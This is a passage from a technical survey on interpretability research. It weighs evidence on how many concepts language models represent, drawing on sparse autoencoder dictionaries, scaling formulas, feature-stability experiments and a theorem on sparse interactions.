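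Their tests of what the features meant also had mixed results. The GPT-4 dictionary had features for technical concepts, such as algebraic rings, and features that responded to one concept in several languages. However, a large share of randomly chosen activations did not match a single clear concept. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, says that many features were active with no clear pattern, and that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features.

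### What a larger dictionary leaves out

A bigger dictionary would presumably add features for rarer concepts, but it might not account for everything. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries. With 32 active features and $n$ features in total, it comes to approximately

$$L(n)=1.49\,n^{-0.163}+0.20.$$

An error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activity. According to the formula, a dictionary of 131,072 features has an error of 0.42, and one of 16.8 million has an error of 0.30. Even an unlimited dictionary would have an error of 0.20. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 lowers this minimum only to about 0.18. These values assume fully trained dictionaries, and the researchers lacked the computing power to fully train their largest one.

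The floor surprised the researchers, because a large enough dictionary could in principle have a separate feature for every pattern of activity and so reproduce all of it. They guess that some of the activity has little structure or is pure noise. If so, part of what a model does at a layer is not a sum of a few concepts, however many concepts the dictionary contains. A fitted curve is not strong evidence about dictionaries far larger than any in the data, but it counts against the idea that everything missing must be rare concepts.

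### More recent dictionaries

Later dictionaries have not settled the total, because many are much smaller. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how models choose which language to write in, uses public dictionaries for Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models.

The dictionaries in Google's Gemma Scope 2 (2025) have tens or hundreds of thousands of features, of which hundreds are active at a time. That is similar to the number active for Claude 3 Sonnet, although these dictionaries are around a hundred times smaller. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same basic encoder and decoder, and its title reflects the current scale of such work. The two dictionaries from 2024 remain among the largest with published details.

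Small dictionaries take less compute to train and are easier to search, so their popularity isn't evidence that models have fewer concepts than people thought in 2024. But it does mean that the estimates of billions and trillions of concepts are still extrapolations.

Some of the extra features in a large dictionary are finer divisions of features in a smaller one, a problem the third view builds on. For example, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet corresponds to eleven in the largest. Others seem to be new. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

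*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect new features in larger dictionaries. It assumes that a model's activity is built from a fixed set of basic features, and proves that, under certain conditions on the text, a dictionary too small to hold them all approximately recovers some of them. As the dictionary grows, it recovers more, starting with the most common. Some features of a small dictionary should therefore reappear in every larger one, and dictionaries trained on different kinds of text should share the features that are common in both. A large enough dictionary should also contain general features alongside their more specific versions, so a "San Francisco" feature can remain when the city's districts get their own features. Because the proof assumes a fixed set of features, it can't show that a real model has one.

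### Why the inventory might grow with the model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues gave a general argument for growth in the inventory in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). As language models get more parameters and data, their average prediction error falls smoothly, following a power law. They propose that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. On their account, a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. The ability to continue a numbered list might be one.

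Models learn the most frequently useful units first. The theory assumes that the $k$-th most useful unit matters for a share of predictions proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number. If a model has learned the first $n$ units, its avoidable error comes from all the others:

$$\sum_{k>n}k^{-(\alpha+1)}\approx\frac{1}{\alpha}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

If each unit takes up a fixed number of parameters, doubling the parameters doubles $n$. With $\alpha=0.1$, that lowers the avoidable error by only 7%, and halving the error requires an inventory 1,024 times as large.

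A similar calculation relates $n$, the number of units a model learns, to the amount of training text. If learning a unit takes a fixed number of examples that use it, $n$ grows in proportion to the amount of text raised to the power $1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.1$, ten times as much text gives about eight times as many units.

The theory fits toy networks that learn many small tasks of unequal frequency. Their error on each task drops suddenly, while the average error across tasks falls smoothly. In real language models, the error on some tokens drops sharply at a certain model size, but on others it falls gradually. Under the theory, the gradual declines happen because several units contribute to the same prediction. That explanation is reasonable but makes the theory harder to test. Other theories predict power laws without assuming discrete units, so the smooth curve alone can't show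 that units exist.

Recent work on training suggests that it is too simple to say a model either has a concept or lacks it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties of words, such as part of speech, through 19 stages in the training of two small language models. At each stage they measured how easily a simple classifier could read each property from the model's activity, and how strongly the training signal (the direction of change that would improve next-token prediction) concentrated on that property.

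For 11 of the 12 properties in one model and 9 in the other, the training signal had its first clear peak before the classifier's fastest improvement. For some properties, the signal stayed high or peaked again much later. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may need continual reinforcement to learn a concept, or may learn it at several points. Part of speech is a much broader property than the units in the theory, so this tests the theory only indirectly, and it does not measure the inventory's size.

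### What the scaling measurements add

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for the long list of concepts that the theory predicts. As the dictionary grows, the error keeps falling as a power law toward a floor above zero. If a model had only 10,000 concepts, we might expect the error to stop falling once the dictionary had about 10,000 features. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found the same pattern in lists of numbers that represent whole scientific abstracts. A dictionary ten times as large reduced the error by 24% to 34%, depending on the number of active features.

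A power law alone is weak evidence, though, because noise produces one too. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on random numbers, doubling the dictionary size cut the error by about 3%. For GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, doubling it cut the error by about 16%. This much larger drop suggests that the real model has structure for a dictionary to find.

These results concern the length of the list within one model. The most direct evidence on whether the list grows with model size comes from the same researchers, who compared models of different sizes in the GPT-4 family, with 32 active features in each case. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. We can't tell from this comparison whether larger models have more concepts, because two other differences could produce the same result. Larger models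 have more numbers to rebuild at each layer, and they may use more concepts at once, in which case 32 features would leave more out.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied single neurons in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters.

 

A neuron counted as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it was active at least 95% of the times one of those tokens appeared. The tokens were usually forms of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

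Larger models had more of these detectors, and the 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351. Each of its layers covered at most 1,500 tokens, but the layers covered mostly different ones, so together they covered more than 10,000. Detectors for pairs and triples of tokens followed the same trend. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception, as its neurons were not specialised in this way. It applies a standard rescaling step at a different point within each layer than the other models do, so how easily we can find concepts in neurons depends partly on design details.

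Larger OPT models have more tokens with a neuron of their own, but they don't have more tokens to tell apart, because all the OPT models use the same vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The 5,351 detectors are therefore not a count of concepts. Voita and colleagues explain the growth by the number of neurons available. Early layers deal with simple patterns such as particular words. These are limited in number, so a model with more neurons can reserve some for individual patterns. Later layers deal with finer distinctions of meaning, which are far too numerous to have one neuron each.

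The same study found that in some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on over 20 million tokens of text. Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Similarly, a dictionary feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably look dead in a sample of 10 million. Counts of live features and neurons therefore tend to miss the rare concepts that would make an inventory large.

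### Few at a time, many in total

Supporters of this view agree with the Shanghai group that only a small part of what a model could use matters for any one output, but their "few" is a larger number. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues give 50 to 150 interactions for a whole input, whereas the figure of under 300 features is for one token at one layer. A twelve-token text could have about 3,600 active features at that layer, counting repeats, and a model has many layers. Many active features may have little influence on the next token, though, so the number that matter for a prediction could be much lower than the number active.

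On this view, the whole inventory of concepts is large. Li and Zhang's short shared lists each covered a single category, but Claude 3 Sonnet has to deal with chemical elements, London boroughs, computer code and several languages. A list made for one of these subjects would be little use for the others.

The case for millions of features is reasonably good, though many entries in the dictionaries have no clear meaning. The case for billions depends on how models represent rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues note that a model without a feature for New York City could still represent it by combining "large non-capital city" with "in New York state". A thousand features of each kind would give a million such pairs. If models mostly represent rare concepts this way, the missing boroughs are combinations of features already in the dictionary, and the inventory could be far smaller than the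 number of concepts the model can represent.

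## The third view: there is no fixed set of concepts to count

The third view is that a language model represents a great deal, but nothing in the model determines how to divide what it represents into separate concepts, so neither "few" nor "many" is the right answer. For example, if a model can represent New York City by combining two broader features, the number of concepts depends on whether we count the combination. On this view, the same ambiguity occurs throughout the model.

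In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) say that a definite list of concepts would have to be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no entry breaks down into simpler ones. They call such a list canonical. Their experiments cast doubt on whether sparse autoencoders can find one, though they are unsure whether one exists.

### Different starting points and different sizes

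A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers. If a model's activity divides into concepts in only one way, two autoencoders trained on the same layer from different random starts should learn the same features, in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and changed only the random start.

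Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if pairing by encoder weights (which determine when it is active) and pairing by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of the features were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

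Adding more dictionaries reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary still had no counterpart in the other eight. These unmatched features were harder to explain on average, but many were intelligible. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest feature in another dictionary responded to fragments inside longer words, often in other languages.

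The 42% overlap also depended partly on how the autoencoders were designed and trained. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Dictionaries with the ordinary sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK dictionaries. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used the ordinary penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% of features in common.

Leask and colleagues instead varied the dictionary size, using eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small that ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features made the rebuilt activity more accurate, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 features had one for "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had no similar feature. Other features made the result worse because they repeated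 information the smaller dictionary already had. These worked only as replacements for existing features.

Some of the replacements resembled several features of the smaller dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with a network that represents coloured shapes. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for each object. A larger dictionary can instead have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity rule favours the larger dictionary because fewer features are active at once, although it contains no new information.

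To test whether real features were combinations of this kind, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder to rebuild the feature directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary from only 2,304 parts. It used about four parts per direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The researchers then gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

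That is good evidence that many features are not atomic. But the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes one feature from another. "Einstein" may be partly a combination of these parts and partly a separate concept.

### Whether a fixed list could still exist

Dictionaries could disagree because there is no list of concepts to find, or because there is one and the tool is bad at finding it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, show that the second explanation is a real possibility. They built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on it.

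When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in text are, all four methods accounted for about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the closely related BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. Someone comparing those two dictionaries might conclude that the activity had no definite features, even though the researchers had put 3,200 in it.

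More training data also makes dictionaries agree more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK on Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. The dictionaries reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference did long before their features matched, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features are the right ones.

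Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the match becomes perfect as the data grows without limit. One assumption is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features. The third view is that they don't, so the theorem can't be used against it.

They also report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that features that change with the random start contribute little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur from one start to the next. Two dictionaries might therefore capture the same information in those dimensions but divide it into different features. The third view would then be right about part of the activity, but apparently not the part that contributes most to the reconstruction and the predictions.

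*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* responds most directly to the third view. Besides the recovery result for small dictionaries, it proves that if a model's activity is a sum of a few features from a fixed list, that list is the only efficient one. Any shorter list that still rebuilds the activity exactly must allow at least twice as many features to be active at once.

The proof requires the strengths of the active features to vary freely. Without that variation, when every blue square is equally blue and equally square, one "blue square" feature describes them all. But if blueness and squareness vary independently, a single direction can't match every mixture of the two, so separate features for colour and shape describe the objects better. So whether a combination can be treated as a basic concept depends on how the model uses its parts.

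The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had counterparts in all five of the larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. In hierarchies such as places and species, some broad features faded as the dictionary grew and then returned in a still larger one. We would not expect them to return if larger dictionaries only divided concepts more finely.

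These results make it hard to argue that features are entirely arbitrary. But they leave out 30% of the features even in a fairly small dictionary, and embedding models do a different task from models that predict the next token. A core of common features seems to recur, but nobody has shown that rare features do, and rare features would make up most of a list of millions.

### The activity that no dictionary explains

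A complete list of concepts would also have to account for all of the model's activity. The fitted curve for the GPT-4 dictionaries suggested that some error would remain no matter how large the dictionaries became. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remaining error in 329 public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models.

A linear formula could predict about half of a dictionary's error from the original activity in typical cases, with a range of 15% to 72%. If the errors were random noise, the formula would predict almost nothing. The size of the error was even more predictable, and larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

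The predictable part of the error shrinks as dictionaries grow. It probably contains features missing from the smaller dictionaries, as supporters of a vast inventory would expect. The other part, which Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, is harder for them to explain, because in the middle layers of two Gemma models it stayed roughly constant across dictionaries of very different sizes when the number of active features was held fixed.

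Several tests suggest that the nonlinear error is not just a pile of missing features. One of them uses the squared length of a list of numbers. If the list is a sum of features at right angles, each with a direction of length 1, its squared length is the sum of the squared strengths:

$$\lVert x\rVert^2=\sum_i f_i^2.$$

Suppose each feature's strength $f_i$ is either zero or a fixed value $c_i$. Then $f_i^2$ equals $c_i f_i$, so the squared length is a weighted sum of the strengths, which a linear formula can predict. The prediction was almost perfect for the original activity but notably worse for the nonlinear error.

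Engels and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on each part of the error. The dictionary for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are small, but the nonlinear part affected the model's predictions about as much as its size would suggest, so we can't dismiss it as harmless noise.

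Some of the nonlinear error may come from the dictionary itself. The rebuilt activity alone predicts half of this error, although Engels and colleagues warn that the figure may mislead, because they calculate the error from the rebuilt activity. They also tried a more careful method of choosing which features to activate, which reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. In other layers the nonlinear part did shrink somewhat as dictionaries grew, though fewer dictionaries were available there.

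The researchers conclude that sparse autoencoders have room to get "better, not just bigger". The almost perfect result for the original activity supports the idea that it consists of many separate features. But the experiments are evidence against the hope that a long enough list of the kind of features sparse autoencoders now find would explain everything.

### Days of the week

Even information that a model clearly has may be hard to count. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week, and the months of the year, in a circle. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, we can write the position of day $k$ as

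$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because moving one day forward is a turn of about 51 degrees. If Monday is day 0, five days after Thursday is day 3 + 5 = 8, which is one full turn plus one day, or Tuesday. Experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use their circles for such sums. The circles also reflect continuous time, so positions between two days can have a meaning too.

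One could count this as one concept (the day of the week), two (the two coordinates) or seven (the days). A sparse autoencoder doesn't settle the count, because the number of features depends on how many the researcher allows to be active at once. If only one can be active, seven evenly spaced directions miss a point halfway between two neighbours by 19% of its squared length, and seventy directions miss it by 0.2%. Adding more directions keeps improving the fit, but no number of them completes the list. If two can be active, three directions are enough to reach every point exactly.

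The 2024 paper responds by allowing features with more than one dimension. It looks for irreducible features, which don't separate into simpler ones, and revises the superposition hypothesis to include them. The day circle then counts as one feature. This partly answers the third view, since a list can contain circles as well as directions and still have a definite length. The third view needs the stronger claim that nothing determines where one such shape ends and another begins, and a few circles don't establish that.

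Researchers also disagree about the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) proposes that the days are better described as spokes. Part of the dispute is about the gaps between the days. In ordinary text, a model's activity for a weekday often falls in one of these gaps. The model might be representing a time between two days, or the surrounding text might be shifting the positions of all seven days together.

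To separate these explanations, the study collected 49,678 passages ending in a weekday and replaced the last word of each with every day in turn. If all seven positions shift together, a point in a gap between days isn't evidence of an in-between time. The study also measured whether the model's answer is more sensitive to changes in the gaps than to changes at the days themselves. Higher sensitivity in the gaps would suggest a switch from one category to the next rather than smooth movement around a circle. This matters for the third view because seven separate categories would be much easier to count than positions on a continuous circle.

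### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Supporters of large dictionaries often cite as evidence that the features are easy to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this evidence in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random parameters. These models have learned nothing about language, so any concepts in them can't come from training.

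They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each dictionary, they picked 100 features at random and had a language model describe each one from passages where it was active. The language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

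The likely reason is that a random network still turns each word into its own pattern of activity, much the same each time the word appears. A feature that responds only to "serendipitous" is very easy to describe. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word fresh random numbers, scores fell nearly to chance. The sparse structure may therefore come partly from the text, in which most words are rare, and a network can preserve it without any training.

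The trained networks did differ in their later layers, where features responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Features in the random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues therefore stress that dictionaries for trained models may well find meaningful features, and that the problem is the average interpretability score. They also cite research on chess in which sparse autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

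Korznikov and colleagues made the challenge harder by leaving the language model alone and randomising part of the dictionary. In one version, they fixed every feature's direction at random. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, so that chance largely determined which texts activated a feature. In a third, they let the directions move during training but kept each one within a cosine of 0.8 of its random start. They compared these with ordinary dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

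| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt activity | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a known concept in a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is only partly random, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn. Even so, the results show that a dictionary can do well on the standard tests without an unrestricted search for the model's own directions.

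This may also help explain the differences that Paulo and Belrose found. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that in ordinary training, too, the error levels off early, while the directions are still near their starting values. If small adjustments to a random list are good enough, there is little reason to expect training to produce the same list each time.

Both studies weaken the case for using the number of entries in a dictionary to estimate how many concepts a model has, because a network that has learned no concepts could produce a similar count. Neither study shows that language models lack definite concepts.

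### Whether a complex system needs a long explanation

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott make a more general argument against trying to explain AI models from their smallest parts upwards. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron. In such systems, many weak influences combine, and there may be no short list of causes. They call it an assumption that an AI model reasons by processes people can grasp.

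Their most relevant argument is about size. The parameters of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up a kilobyte. If the short explanation captured everything, a far smaller model should be able to do the same job. So a short explanation must leave something out, and they expect it to leave out the unusual cases, where mistakes are most dangerous. This kind of loss occurred in the artificial-data experiment, where dictionaries found the common directions and missed the rare ones.

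This is a strong objection to the claim that a small inventory of concepts explains the model, but a much weaker one to the claim that few concepts matter for each prediction. The largest GPT-2 dictionary that Leask and colleagues used has 98,304 features, each with 768 encoder weights and a direction of 768 numbers. Describing one layer therefore takes about 151 million numbers, more than the roughly 124 million parameters in all of GPT-2 small, so the dictionary fails as a summary of the model. But only about 44 of its features are active on an average token, few enough for a person to read all their descriptions.

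Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give its work on sparse autoencoders lower priority, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that the model may have no neat set of concepts, but a poor result on one task could equally mean that the dictionary lacked the right feature.

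Interpretability researchers have mostly defended partial explanations rather than complete ones. Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive whose optimistic essay Hendrycks and Hiscott were answering, had pointed to research in which interpretability helped people understand patterns that AI systems find in biological data. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activity, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. Both groups keep the features but give up on a definitive count.

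Hendrycks and Hiscott don't reject concepts either. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. Researchers can do this for honesty without knowing how many other concepts the model has, or whether there is a fixed number.

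## Whether the proof of sparsity depends on a network's size

Until 2023, the evidence for sparse interactions was a series of counts, each from a particular network. Such counts can't establish whether interactions are also sparse in a much larger, untested model. In their paper on the emergence of sparse interaction primitives, Ren, Gao and colleagues set three conditions on a network's output scores and proved a limit on the number of salient interactions in any network that meets them. Neither the conditions nor the limit includes the number of parameters.

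### The three conditions

The conditions are stated in terms of $u(S)=v(S)-v(\emptyset)$, the score when only the words in $S$ are visible minus the score when every word is masked. For a text of $n$ words, let $\bar u^{(m)}$ be the average of $u(S)$ over all sets $S$ of exactly $m$ words.

1. Limited order: no interaction involves more than $M$ words, where $M$ is less than $n$. In symbols, $I(S)=0$ whenever $|S|>M$.
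2. Monotonicity: the average score never falls as more words become visible, so $\bar u^{(m')}\le\bar u^{(m)}$ whenever $m'\le m$.
3. Gradual loss: masking doesn't destroy the average score too quickly. For some positive number $p$, $\bar u^{(m')}\ge\left(\frac{m'}{m}\right)^{p}\bar u^{(m)}$ whenever $m'\le m$.

Gradual loss is a weak requirement unless $p$ is small. A text with half its words visible must keep at least half of the rise in the score if $p$ is 1, but only about a thousandth if $p$ is 10. Idioms require a larger $p$. In the invented scores for "green hand", one visible word raises the score by 0.35 on average and both words raise it by 4.5, which requires a $p$ of about 3.7. Other words in the sentence that help on their own would lower the $p$ required.

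Ren, Gao and colleagues justify the order limit with the example of an interaction among 100 words. They think a network would rarely learn such a pattern except by overfitting, because masking any one of the words would remove the whole effect. They base the other two conditions on the fact that classifiers often receive partly hidden inputs. A good classifier should still work on these, and should be more confident when less of the input is hidden.

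The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Zhang, Cheng and colleagues note when restating them. A network can therefore fail to meet them and still have few interactions.

### From the conditions to a limit

Let $A^{(k)}$ be the sum of the effects of all $k$-word interactions, counting negative effects as negative. If we choose $m$ visible words at random, the chance that they include a particular set of $k$ words is $c_k=\binom{m}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. Since the score is the sum of the effects of all the fully visible sets, its average is

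$$\bar u^{(m)}=c_1A^{(1)}+c_2A^{(2)}+\dots+c_MA^{(M)}.$$

Monotonicity keeps this average at or above zero, and gradual loss keeps it at or below $m^p\,\bar u^{(1)}$. The same few sums $A^{(k)}$ must satisfy these limits for every $m$, which restricts their size. The proof shows that they grow roughly as $n^{p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction discussed below.

The last step turns a sum into a count. If the two-word effects are all positive and add up to 3.8, at most 20 of them can reach a threshold of 0.19. If negative effects cancel half of the total size, as many as 40 can. Let $\tau$ be the threshold and $\eta^{(k)}$ the share that survives cancellation, which is the sum of the $k$-word effects divided by the sum of their absolute sizes. The number of salient $k$-word interactions, $R^{(k)}$, then satisfies

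$$R^{(k)}\le\frac{\bar u^{(1)}}{\tau\,|\eta^{(k)}|}\left|\lambda^{(k)}n^{p+\delta}+\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor p\rfloor-1}a^{(k)}_i n^i\right|.$$

Here $\lambda^{(k)}$ lies between −1 and 1, and each coefficient $a^{(k)}_i$ is smaller than $n$ in absolute value. If $p$ is below 2, at most one of the $a$ terms remains. The correction $\delta$ can be large if the sums for different orders nearly cancel in the averages. The proof bounds $\delta$ by a formula that depends on the particular network, so no single bound holds for all networks.

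The theorem's weak point is that effects can cancel. For any function, the effects add up to the total rise in the score. If all the effects are positive, a rise of 4.5 can include at most 23 effects of 0.19, so a network can have thousands of effects that size only if most of them cancel. The theorem's conditions can't rule this out, because they concern averages. For example, suppose a network meets all three conditions on a ten-word text. Adding 1 to the effects of half of the 252 possible five-word sets and subtracting 1 from the effects of the other half would leave the averages unchanged. The network would still meet the conditions, but it could have about 250 more salient interactions.

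Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is much higher when positive and negative effects almost cancel, but argue that it is still far below the number of possible interactions unless $\eta^{(k)}$ is exponentially small. So the theorem shows that there are few salient interactions if there is little cancellation, and researchers have to measure how much cancellation there is.

### Ten words and a thousand words

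In the group's tests on language models, which used ten words per text, $p$ was around 0.9 to 1.5. The average limit for each model, summed over all orders, was between 184 and 293. The table applies the same values of $p$ to a thousand words. Its last row assumes that everything in the formula except $n$ stays the same.

| | 10 words | 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| Possible combinations | 1,024 | about $10^{301}$ |
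| $n^p$ for $p=0.9$ | 8 | 500 |
| $n^p$ for $p=1.5$ | 32 | 32,000 |
| Limit on salient interactions | 184 to 293 | about 12,000 to 290,000 |

A set of 290,000 interactions would still be sparse in the mathematical sense, because it is a negligible share of the $10^{301}$ possible ones, but nobody would call it a small number of concepts.

The other quantities might well change, though. If a thousand words raise the score by the same total as ten words did, each word contributes less on average. In the most favourable case, this smaller contribution exactly offsets the growth of $n^p$, and the limit is no higher than for ten words. The theorem is therefore compatible with either a few hundred or hundreds of thousands of salient interactions in a long text.

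Measuring how the averages behave on long texts would take fairly little compute. Ren, Gao and colleagues suggest testing the model on a random sample of masked versions for each number of visible words. With 100 samples for each number, a thousand-word text would take about 100,000 runs. This would estimate $p$ and test monotonicity, but it wouldn't measure the order limit or the cancellation, which depend on the individual interactions.

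### The argument that size doesn't matter

Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than the architecture, and they rule out sparse parameters as the reason. They found fairly sparse interactions in LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. If they are right, a model with a trillion parameters should be no different in this respect from a small one trained for the same task.

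The network's size doesn't appear in the formula, but it could matter indirectly, because $M$, $p$ and $\eta^{(k)}$ depend on the function the network learned, and a larger network may learn a different one. It might learn more exceptions to general patterns, or it might have fewer random quirks. The theorem doesn't determine which will happen, so researchers have to check the conditions for each model.

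They also have to check different kinds of prompt, because predicting the next token involves many different tasks. Masking a few words might do little harm when the model is completing a film review but ruin its answer when it is adding up a bill.

The theorem concerns one prediction at a time, so it doesn't limit the total number of concepts in the network. The paper also tries to prove by contradiction that interactions must recur across inputs, because the network would otherwise contain an "explosively large" number of patterns. But a huge number of patterns isn't a contradiction, and supporters of the second view think language models contain that many.

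### Checks on three language models

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset. Each passage was the first 30 or more words of a paragraph, and the model had to predict the next word. The researchers masked combinations of ten meaningful words and left the rest of the passage visible. For each model, the table gives the share of passages that met the monotonicity condition, the average number of salient interactions, and the average limit from the theorem.

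| Model | Monotone passages | Interactions if monotone | Interactions if not | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 90% | 29 | 43 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 85% | 51 | 80 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87% | 30 | 66 | 184 |

Passages that broke monotonicity had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many interactions as the others, but still few of the 1,024 possible. The limit was about six or seven times the actual number, and it varied widely between passages.

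Monotonicity held for most passages, but the way the researchers selected passages probably helped. To keep the predictions meaningful, they discarded passages where the model predicted a word such as "the" or "a", and those where showing all ten words raised the score by less than 1 for OPT, 2 for LLaMA or 3 for Aquila. But we would most expect the average to dip along the way when the total rise is small. The percentages therefore describe predictions of content words that clearly depended on the ten chosen words.

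The order limit also looked reasonable, since interactions among many words were close to zero in all three models. But the condition is easy to meet because the researchers set $M$ at 9, which for a ten-word text excludes only one of the 1,024 sets, the one with all ten words. They also measured the interactions after removing noise and allowing OR interactions, both of which can reduce high-order effects.

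They explain the passages that broke monotonicity by saying that text is so diverse that a language model is hard to train fully, and they restrict the theory to well-trained networks. This could become an excuse for any failure, but it also implies that the share of such passages should shrink as models get better. In 2026, Lou and colleagues studied newer models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, and could have tested this. They restated the conditions and plotted how quickly the interaction strengths fell, but didn't report whether the models met the conditions.

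### Texts that break the conditions

A single word that reverses the meaning of a text can break monotonicity. Suppose a text reads "The critic was lying when he called the film" and continues with nine one-word compliments. Each visible compliment lowers the score for "bad" by 0.4 if "lying" is masked and raises it by 0.4 if "lying" is visible. If only these ten words can be masked, the average change in the score is −0.36 with one of them visible, −0.6 with three and +3.6 with all ten. The average falls before it rises, but 18 interactions describe the function exactly. Nine are single compliments, with an effect of −0.4 each, and nine are pairs of a compliment and "lying", with an effect of +0.8 each.

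A model's score on a bill with ten amounts can violate both the order limit and the gradual-loss condition. If the score for the correct total rises only when all ten amounts are visible, the average rise is zero when nine or fewer are visible, so no value of $p$ satisfies the gradual-loss condition. This function is still as sparse as possible, because it has only one interaction. But that interaction contains all ten amounts, so we learn nothing from it about how the model adds them.

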